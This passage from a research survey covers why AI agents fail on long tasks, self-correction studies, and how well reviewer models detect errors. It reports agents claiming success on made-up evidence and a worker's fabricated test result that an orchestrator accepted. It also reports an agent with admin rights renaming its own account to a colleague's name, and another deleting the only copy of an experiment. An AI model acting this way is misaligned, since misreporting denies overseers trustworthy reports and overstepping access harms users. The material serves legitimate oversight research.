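Claude drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and settled the final labels. Their agreement on timing was at least 0.94, compared with 0.64 in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Starting from the same draft probably made it easier for them to agree.

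The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the error that decided its outcome at step 7. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In between, at about step 12, came what Zhao and colleagues call lock-in, the point after which the agent never made a successful correction. Within a single run, the median gap between the error and lock-in was just one step, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. (Medians across different runs do not subtract neatly, so this is compatible with steps 7 and 12.)

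In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command didn't change the current folder and printed nothing. GPT-5 took the lack of output to mean that the command had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder and saw no error message until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. Checking the current folder at step 3 would have caught the mistake.

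In 58% of failures, the agent could have avoided the decisive error with information that was already available. A false assumption about the task or the computer, which the agent never checked, caused 31% of failures, and missing knowledge or skill caused 33%. The categories differ from those for the multi-agent runs, but the main finding is similar, and these results come from newer models, different tasks and a much larger sample.

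Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so errors were common in those runs too. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

This comparison suggests that using evidence matters more than receiving it, but it probably exaggerates the difference. In a failed run, responses count only if they come before lock-in, which often happens before the first visible signal, while a successful run has no such cutoff. Harder tasks may also produce signals that are harder to interpret, which would make agents look less responsive on tasks they were likely to fail anyway.

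In 82% of failed runs, the agent kept working for some time after lock-in. Some agents tried to fix the wrong problem, which took up 39% of all steps after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, and in most of these runs it began doing so at or after lock-in. A reviewer that reads only the closing report therefore relies on the agent's account when it is least trustworthy.

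### The agent that renamed its own account

Wang and colleagues also describe a run outside the 95 in which the agent had several chances to notice its mistake. It took place in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company that researchers use to test agents on office work. The agent, running on Amazon's Nova Pro model, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server.

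The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. Its second browser action was to open the user management page. Seven actions later, it had changed its own account's name and username to "Alex Turner", so the directory now listed two accounts with that name.

Next, the agent guessed addresses for the repository and the company wiki, but neither worked. Two web searches also failed. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". The conversation's header showed that the message would go to Mike.

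From then on, the agent answered every prompt to continue by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. It did this 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had copied nothing, started no server and never restored the account's name.

The evidence appeared on the screen twice, in the duplicate name and in the message header. A rule against editing the user directory would have stopped the first mistake, and checking that the recipient was the intended colleague would have caught the second. A limit on identical waiting turns would have ended the run much sooner. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have been enough, because the account in the chat system would still have had the wrong name.

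None of the 95 runs changed a shared or outside system in this way. They were all question answering or programming in sandboxes (closed test environments), so they can't be used to estimate how often agents' errors do lasting damage elsewhere.

### Which checks could have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which types of control could have observed the error and acted on the part of the system that contained it. Claude could name several types but had to pick one as the most direct.

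| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the worker did not use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| A task contract that fixes the goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 64 runs (67%) | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 runs (43%) | 17 runs |
| A rule that stops or escalates a stalled run | 38 runs (40%) | 14 runs |
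| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 runs (38%) | 20 runs |

The independent judge applies most widely, but the most direct control was most often a recorded source, mainly because a system could reject the invented facts by refusing to store any claim without a source.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the contaminated state had spread to shared material, which restoring one agent would not clean. Even in the 35 runs where restoring the agent would have been enough, something would first have had to find the error.

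Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place to test them. The 74% figure adds little to the finding that 72% of runs contained contradicting evidence, since it mostly counts the runs in which a judge would have had such evidence to read. In 26 runs, a second, independent error also led to the failure, so catching the first might not have prevented it.

In a test closer to a real judge, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 coding runs, half of which failed, and asked whether each run had already passed lock-in. When the model had the task's requirements, its precision was 82% and its recall was 28.8%. When it had only the task's name, recall fell to 18.2%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

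The tasks and the question differ from those in the 95 runs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a judge may catch far fewer errors than it could. The requirements helped most where an agent had ignored one of them, raising recall on those errors from 3% to 22%. This gives some experimental support for fixing the task contract at the start and showing it to the reviewer.

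### What "incorrect verification" leaves out

Before this work, researchers usually described a multi-agent failure by labeling its symptom. The best-known set of labels is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues developed from runs of seven frameworks. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: specification problems, such as disobeying the task; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and verification problems, including stopping too early, failing to check and checking incorrectly.

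Such labels take little effort to apply and are useful for counting. Three annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 on 15 runs, and a language model then labelled a set of 1,642. However, the taxonomy reflects the systems it came from, whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context.

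Wang and colleagues applied the MAST modes to their own runs and found that "incorrect verification" fitted 44 of them. The errors behind those 44 failures had five different origins, so a label like this does not show what a better reviewer should have examined.

| Origin of the error that the checker accepted | Runs | What the checker needed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision | 16 | The evidence for the decision, instead of the same reasoning again |
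| An invented fact or result | 16 | The source of the claim |
| A garbled handover | 6 | The user's original task |
| A misread observation | 4 | The page or output that the agent had seen |
| A defective task description | 2 | Whether the description made sense at all |

Telling the checker to be more careful would not help much with the garbled handovers, because even a careful checker could verify a correct solution to the wrong task.

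In one run from the MAST collection, a claim became a test result as it passed between agents. HyperAgent, a system with an orchestrator and several workers, had to fix a plotting-library slider that stopped other controls from responding. After the change, a worker wrote a test that opened an interactive window. Nobody operated the window, so the test printed only a message about fonts.

The worker's report nevertheless listed the steps of a test and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The report ended with "The above output is just an example". The orchestrator thanked the worker for running the test, declared the solution tested and ended the task.

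The MAST labels for this run are disobeying a role and withholding information. They describe the workers' behaviour reasonably well, but the orchestrator also received the caveat and left it out. Wang and colleagues propose that a system should accept the word "tested" only with a link to a record of the test, and that the orchestrator must read the record itself. In this run, the record would have contained one message about fonts.

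## Does an agent catch its own mistakes when it looks back?

The planner in the purchasing system could review its own note by rereading "€40 per unit" and judging whether that seems right, or by opening the price list again. Rereading the note gives the planner no information that it lacked when it made the mistake. Opening the list provides feedback, which here means new information from outside the model, such as a source document, a failed test or an error message.

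### Looking again with nothing new

When a model reviews its own work without outside information, researchers call it intrinsic self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the first clear negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, look for problems in their answer, and then answer again. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems at first, 183 after one review and 178 after two. On commonsense questions, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

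Earlier studies had reported gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a model could not change an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. Another study's review prompt had included useful instructions that the original question lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the question, the first answers scored 81.8% and the reviewed ones 75.1%.

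These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic behind the losses applies to any model. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Zhang writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − a) × r − a × h

where:

- a is the share of answers that were right before the review.
- r is the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that the review corrects.
- h is the harm rate, the share of right answers that the review spoils.

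When a model is usually right, reviewing its answers gives it more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Four of Zhang's results show how much this matters.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
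| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, mathematics | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers. It still lost accuracy, because nearly nine in ten of its answers were right to begin with. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which reasons at length before it answers, would have needed a harm rate below 2.2% to gain anything. (A length limit cut off much of its reasoning, so it might do better with more room.)

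Across 29 open-weight models, reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Telling a model to be tougher on itself did not help. Zhang tried five wordings of the review instruction on 11 models, starting from the same first answers each time. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, though the neutral wording lowered it least. Wordings that pushed the model to change its answer made it change more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

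A system could instead review only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained a simple classifier to select them, using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on the reading questions without review, 72.3% when it reviewed every answer, and 86.0% when it reviewed only those the classifier selected. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, reviewing every answer raised accuracy on causal inference from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and they suggest that developers should test any such selection rule on the model and task in question.

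### Answers that are easy to check

Self-review works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on satisfiability problems, which involve finding true and false values that meet a long list of conditions. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the conditions one at a time. Review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

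The same procedure did little for a strong model on expert-level exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. The review changed 10.6% of the answers from wrong to right but 9.3% from right to wrong, so counting only the corrections would greatly overstate its benefit.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each part of a reasoning benchmark. Review helped more on the parts rated easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. The comparison with the baseline somewhat favors self-review, because a reviewed answer takes two or three model calls and a baseline answer takes one. Huang and colleagues had argued that self-review should be compared with a majority vote over several separate attempts, which Stav and colleagues did not test. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a second try, though that seems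 less likely to explain the satisfiability results, where the models left nearly all their right answers unchanged.

Developers can also train models to review themselves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to write mathematical proofs and find faults in them, and was rewarded for fixing those faults before submitting the proof. The training included a check on whether the reported faults were real, which discourages a reviewer from inventing problems. The model did well on competition mathematics.

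Even skillful rereading would not confirm the error in the planner's note about light bulbs, because only the price list contradicts it. A well-trained planner might at least treat the note as doubtful and look up the price.

### Missing knowledge, or a check that never starts

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge but never checks. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the opening of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers with a fresh reply. The easiest items are as simple as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply.

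To calculate the blind spot, Tsui divides a model's accuracy after its "own" error by its accuracy after a user's error, then subtracts the result from 1. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 20% of the time after its "own" error and 80% of the time after a user's error would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average for 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%.

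Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, and the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct the errors but needed something to start the check.

The likely reason is the text these models are trained on. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in several collections of training examples. The typical example in ordinary instruction data had none, because people rarely leave false starts in the answers they write. In two large collections for training reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and a few corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

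This is good evidence about errors that a researcher has inserted, but weaker evidence about errors that models make themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The mistakes they caught are ones they could have corrected earlier but did not. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because the check failed for some other reason. Tsui therefore does not offer 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in everyday use.

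The main tests also contain only wrong answers, so they measure how often a model corrects its mistakes but not how often it abandons a right answer. Adding "Wait" after every answer would prompt the model to reconsider the right ones too, and Zhang's results suggest that it would change some of them to wrong ones.

### After the first mistake in a long run

Agents on long tasks get feedback constantly, because they run commands and see the results. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents use this feedback in 2,518 runs of software repair, command-line terminal tasks and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, judging every step by what the agent knew at the time. Language models then checked whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong in its later reasoning.

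The agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. It never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of these runs, and in 72.6% it kept acting or declared the task finished without correcting the mistake. All three failures occurred in 13.7% of the runs. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

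In software repair, agents missed their first mistake in 76% of runs but still solved the task in 72%. In computer use, they usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of runs.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A programming agent can run a test, see it fail and change the code until the test passes, without ever working out which of its earlier decisions was wrong. A terminal task often has no such test, so an agent may know that something is wrong but be unable to confirm a fix. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared existing runs rather than varying the feedback on a given task, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. They also counted every solved run with a mistake as a recovery, so some of the recoveries in software repair may involve mistakes that had little effect.

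Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered at almost the same rate as agents that did not, with a gap of no more than two percentage points. Pooling the tasks would make noticing look harmful, but only because most of the noticing happened in computer use, where few runs recovered anyway. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on noticing and recovery "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. The findings also leave out the 43% of failed runs in which no single step was clearly the first mistake.

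Agents may miss their original mistakes partly because feedback tends to reveal the consequences instead. Faults in reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes, and most of them followed from something earlier. An invalid command produces an error message, but a bad plan usually doesn't, so an agent that responds to error messages will spend much of its effort on the consequences of earlier mistakes.

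### Why the latest step usually looks right

Annotators marked every step of the software and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect, so we can work out what a reviewer would see if it read only the most recent step.

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
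| Average length of a streak of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Failed runs that end on a correct-looking step | 70.7% | 87.6% |

The streak lengths follow from the row above them. If a wrong step is followed by another with probability q, a streak lasts 1/(1 − q) steps on average. In software repair, that is 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps. This assumes that the risk of a wrong step depends only on the step before, which would make 4.8% of all steps wrong in software repair and 11.2% in computer use. The actual shares were 4.3% and 10.9%, so the assumption is a decent approximation.

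After one wrong step, another is about 13 times as likely in software repair and 11 times as likely in computer use. Earlier errors probably cause some of the later ones, but hard tasks would produce clusters of errors even if no error led to another.

A streak can end while the error is still there, so the short streaks are less encouraging than they may seem. The annotators judged each step by the evidence the agent had, so they counted careful work on a false premise as correct. The writer's multiplication in the purchasing system would probably count as correct for the same reason.

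About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. Even with perfect judgment, a reviewer that read only the last step could catch at most 29% of the failed software runs and 12% of the failed computer-use runs. Reading single steps earlier in the run would not help much unless the reviewer happened to look at the right moment. A check on every tenth step would land on a given streak of 1.7 steps about 17% of the time.

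To catch the rest, a reviewer has to compare the current state of the work with the original task and sources, or read back through the earlier decisions. Even then it may struggle. When separate models read failed software and computer-use runs in full, they correctly located the first mistake in fewer than a third of them.

A check of the final result can miss damage as well. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Such cases were rare. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them. But for 97% of the 65 unsafe actions that one judge flagged, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

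### When an agent's past errors stay in view

An agent that looks back also rereads its own errors, and these can affect what it does next. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that answered without reasoning first made more new errors when their history contained more old ones. As a remedy, the researchers told models to verify their previous total at every turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next number.

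Checking earlier steps made Gemma 3 models more accurate at first, but it also filled up their context (the text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy then collapsed sooner and more sharply than without it. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making arithmetic mistakes when recalculating.

Removing old turns worked better for a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. The fewer recent turns were left in its context, the longer it stayed accurate. Removing turns suits a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the word list. An agent with a real task might lose the user's instructions or the one page that contradicts its notes. It would also keep any error already in the latest total.

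The reasoning models that coped with a history full of errors may have done so by ignoring it rather than reviewing it. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers.

To see whether the same thing happens on more realistic tasks, the researchers read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in general question answering, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks looked similar. In a typical case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because an agent can repeat itself for many reasons, and a description of a failed run cannot show that earlier errors caused the later ones.

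### Confidence in finished work

An agent that can't find its error might still recognize that its work is unreliable and ask for help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 difficult programming tasks and three models that are now about a year old. After each attempt, they gave the code change to a new agent running on the same model and asked it for the probability that the change was correct. The new agent could read the code but not run it. This is technically review by a separate agent, but the reviewer has the same knowledge and habits as the agent that wrote the code.

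| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Ranking, ordinary review | Ranking, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ranking columns give the chance that a correct change received a higher estimate than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. If estimates are uniformly too high, a developer can fix them by subtracting the same amount from each. Poor ranking is harder to fix because it means the estimates contain little information about which changes are wrong.

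When the researchers asked for estimates during a run, the models did report less confidence as it went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell in both successful and failed runs, and slightly further in the successful ones. A system that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have been at least as likely to stop a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

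The reviewer gave lower estimates when told to look for bugs instead of being asked whether the change was correct. The share of failed changes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One of the failed changes was a single line meant to make a search return an extra identifier. An ordinary review gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, saw that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

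For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. The ranking of tasks improved for the other two models, but with a sample of 100 tasks, the gains could be chance. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that an ordinary reviewer is too easily reassured by code that looks sensible. In line with this, estimates made before any code existed ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work, although that difference could be chance too.

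### Choosing the wrong kind of check

An agent looking for outside evidence still has to decide what would count as evidence. A short program can check whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure to a customer is adequate takes judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort rules into these two kinds. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but much less on financial and AI regulations, where some models classified too many rules as checkable by a program and others too few.

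On the rules for an AI agent that handles consumer credit, all four models tended to underestimate the need for judgement. They classified between 29% (Claude Opus) and 71% (GPT-4o) of the conditions that needed judgement as needing only a fixed check. A newer reasoning model did so for 92%. This error is more dangerous than the opposite one because nothing then prompts the system to request a closer review.

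One of the rules forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The rule names a database field, but a program can't verify compliance by reading that field, because the agent fills it in and could record consent that the customer did not explicitly give.

Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reliably expose its mistakes, because it can make the same mistake each time. Rhodes had a model extract the facts for each check five times. The readings varied no more for conditions that needed judgement than for those that didn't, and most conditions of both kinds got identical readings all five times.

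The evidence on the credit agent is limited because it comes from one set of 73 conditions, of which 24 counted as needing judgement. The original rules called for both a program and a judge for 20 of those 24, so only four would be left if those 20 counted as suitable for a program. Models also don't always err towards the simple check, since GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models on the regulations.

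The planner in the purchasing system could make the same mistake. It might verify its notes by confirming that every supplier has a price per unit. The current supplier has a price of €40, so the check would pass.

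## Can a separate reviewer tell that a run went wrong, and where?

The company that overpaid for its light bulbs could ask a separate reviewer whether the run went wrong and, if so, which step went wrong first. Researchers score these two tasks, detection and location, separately.

### How researchers score the two tasks

In detection, the reviewer gives one verdict on each run, and researchers calculate the reviewer's recall and precision. They often combine the two into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is low if either figure is low, so a reviewer with 100% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 18%.

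*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two scores for how well a reviewer locates an error. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the reviewer names the exact step whose error caused the failure. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it names belongs to the agent at fault. A reviewer that blamed the planner's order to the first researcher would have the right agent but the wrong step, because the error began in the planner's note. Naming the right agent is easier, since a run has far fewer agents than steps. Some studies also accept an answer within a few steps of the right one.

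### Six models on the TRAVERSE benchmark

Rahman and colleagues turned their labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, with 600 runs of software repair, 721 of computer use and 102 of biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on the step where it occurred, so even a perfect reviewer would not match every label.

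Six models then read each run in full, including the agent's written thoughts, its actions and their results. They had to give the number of the first wrong step or say there was none. This table shows how often they found the first wrong step in runs that contained one.

| Model | Software repair, exact step | Software repair, within three steps | Computer use, exact step | Computer use, within three steps |
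|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.5 gets within three steps of the error in nearly half of the software runs. In those runs, a person would have about seven steps to read instead of an average of 28. That is useful for debugging, but an automatic system that has to undo one particular decision needs the exact step.

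Claude Opus 4.6 looks much worse than the others on software repair mainly because it often answered that there was no mistake, which counts as a wrong location. Of the 306 software runs that contained a mistake, it flagged 97, while GPT-5.5 flagged 251. In the runs they flagged, the two models were about equally good at finding the exact step. Claude Opus 4.6 named it in 22 (23%) and GPT-5.5 in 67 (27%).

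All six did better on biology, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time. Those runs averaged only about 12 steps, and half of the first mistakes came within the first few steps, so there were fewer steps to search. The biology set also has only 38 runs with a mistake.

### Too many flags or too few

Detection scores were higher, but GPT-5.5 tended to flag too many runs and Claude Opus 4.6 too few. In software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the runs with a mistake, and 60.9% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 31.7%, and 66.0% of its flags were right.

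About half of the software runs contain a mistake, so a model's precision can look acceptable even if it flags many sound runs. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs that a reviewer flags, can be calculated from the published figures. GPT-5.5 correctly flagged 251 software runs. At a precision of 60.9%, it must have flagged about 412 in total, so it wrongly flagged about 161 of the 294 sound runs, or 55%. The same calculation gives these approximate rates for all six models.

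| Model | Recall, software repair | Precision, software repair | False-alarm rate, software repair | False-alarm rate, computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 60.9% | 55% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 73.6% | 58.2% | 55% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 60.3% | 48% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.2% | 63.7% | 39% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62.1% | 65.3% | 34% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.0% | 17% | 51% |

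In computer use, even the model that flagged runs least often flagged about half of the sound ones. The best F1 is 88.2% there and 69.9% in software repair. Most of that difference comes from the mix of runs, though Rahman and colleagues take it as evidence that detection is far more reliable in computer use. Three-quarters of the computer-use runs contain a mistake, so a reviewer that flagged every run would have an F1 of 85.7%, compared with 67.5% in software repair. The best models are only about two and a half points better than that on either set. They show more skill in biology, where GPT-5.5 scored 80% and flagging every run would give 54%.

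TRAVERSE counts a run as failed if it contains a labelled mistake, even if the agent solved the task. In the wider collection of software runs, 44% of solved runs and 50% of unsolved runs contained a labelled mistake. A reviewer that detected these mistakes perfectly would therefore be a poor guide to whether the software now worked, and running the project's tests would be a better one.

### When mistakes are rare

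A company would hope that far fewer than half of its agents' runs go wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a mistake, and GPT-5.5 reviews them all with the same recall and false-alarm rate as in software repair. It would flag 82 of the 100 bad runs and about 493 of the 900 sound ones. Someone would then have to check about 575 flagged runs, of which only about one in seven would be bad.

Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about 32 bad runs and miss 68. It would also flag about 153 sound runs, so about one flag in six would be right.

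The reason is the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, which for GPT-5.5 is 82/55, or about 1.5. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a mistake by only about 1.5. If the odds start at 1 to 9, a flag raises them to about 1 to 6. For half of its flags to be right at those starting odds, GPT-5.5 would have to keep its recall at 82% and cut its false-alarm rate from 55% to about 9%.

This assumes that both rates carry over from the benchmark to the company's own runs, but there is good evidence that they can shift. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had four models judge customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Three of the four accepted a Claude agent's failed conversations 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. The Claude agent was stronger, so its failures may have looked more convincing. A company that upgrades its agents should therefore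 measure its reviewer again, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

### Newer models as reviewers

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer their developers' latest models. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the TRAVERSE instructions to two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and to two older ones. The models reviewed runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, tried to repair software. A run failed if the repair did not pass the official tests.

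| Model | Failed runs flagged, of 47 | Successful runs flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 4 |
| o3 | 34 | 3 |

The newer models flagged almost every run, whether it had failed or succeeded. They flagged all ten of a weaker agent's successful runs. Some of those flags could be right, since a successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later corrected. But a software engineer who read the first ten successful runs without knowing how they had ended found a mistake in only one.

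Claude Opus 5.5 read the same pages as the engineer and flagged none of the ten successful runs. It found no mistake in 11 of 30 failed runs, compared with 7 for the engineer. The runs were presented differently to Claude than to the OpenAI models, so the results don't allow a clean comparison between developers. Ten successful runs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

The customer-service conversations show a similar split in a larger sample. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports that GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of the failed conversations but rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted roughly a quarter of the failed conversations and rejected roughly a quarter of the successful ones. If one conversation in ten had failed, about one in nine of GPT-6 Sol's rejections would be correct, compared with a little under one in four of Claude's. That is better than the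 older models did in software repair, but most rejections would still be false alarms.

The older models were also inconsistent about where a run went wrong. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to review the same run three times, it gave the same answer all three times for only 6 of 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so for 19 of 20. Its answers are therefore easier to reproduce, but not necessarily correct.

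### Is the first mistake where the run was lost?

A label for the first mistake is a judgement about a text. Shen and colleagues compared such labels with a measurement. They restored each failed run to its state after a given step and let the same agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded is an estimate of V(h_t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at that step is

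Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

If the agent would succeed 40% of the time from just before step 6 and 10% of the time from just after it, then step 6 lowered its chance of success by 30 percentage points. Over a whole failed run, these losses add up to the agent's original chance of success.

The four judges had labelled 95 different steps that Shen and colleagues could test directly. At 64 of them, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The judges picked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of their 188 answers on failed runs. The engineer's labels had the same problem, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps that the researchers tested.

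The measurement takes many continuations and is still fairly noisy. Each run needed 331 on average, yet in simulations the method identified the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time. Some tests used just 16 continuations on each side of a step, which is too few to detect a small loss reliably. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, so there was no single step to find. Benchmarks that require a single step as the answer are therefore too precise for many failures.

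A label can also explain a failure well even when V barely falls at that step, because V depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose the planner in the purchasing system misreads the price list nearly every time. The chance of success is then close to zero before the planner opens the list, and it barely falls when the planner writes "€40 per unit", even though that note is the error to correct.

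The decision to abandon a run and start again, though, should depend on the loss. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting wherever a judge had placed a label would lower the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. With the newest judges, the drop came mainly from interrupting runs that would have succeeded. Restarting at the best measured point would raise success from 44% to 57%, but finding that point takes hundreds of continuations, so for now it is a benchmark for reviewers and not a practical method.

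### What the reviewer reads, and its instructions

Part of the difficulty may be how developers present a run to the reviewer. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and planted single faults in correct runs. The reviewer, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, its recall was between 34% and 76%.

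The reviewer could not have detected any of these failures, because it read exactly what it read for the clean run. Its recall was therefore the rate at which it flagged clean runs. Mohammadi proposes subtracting that rate from recall, which gives zero here.

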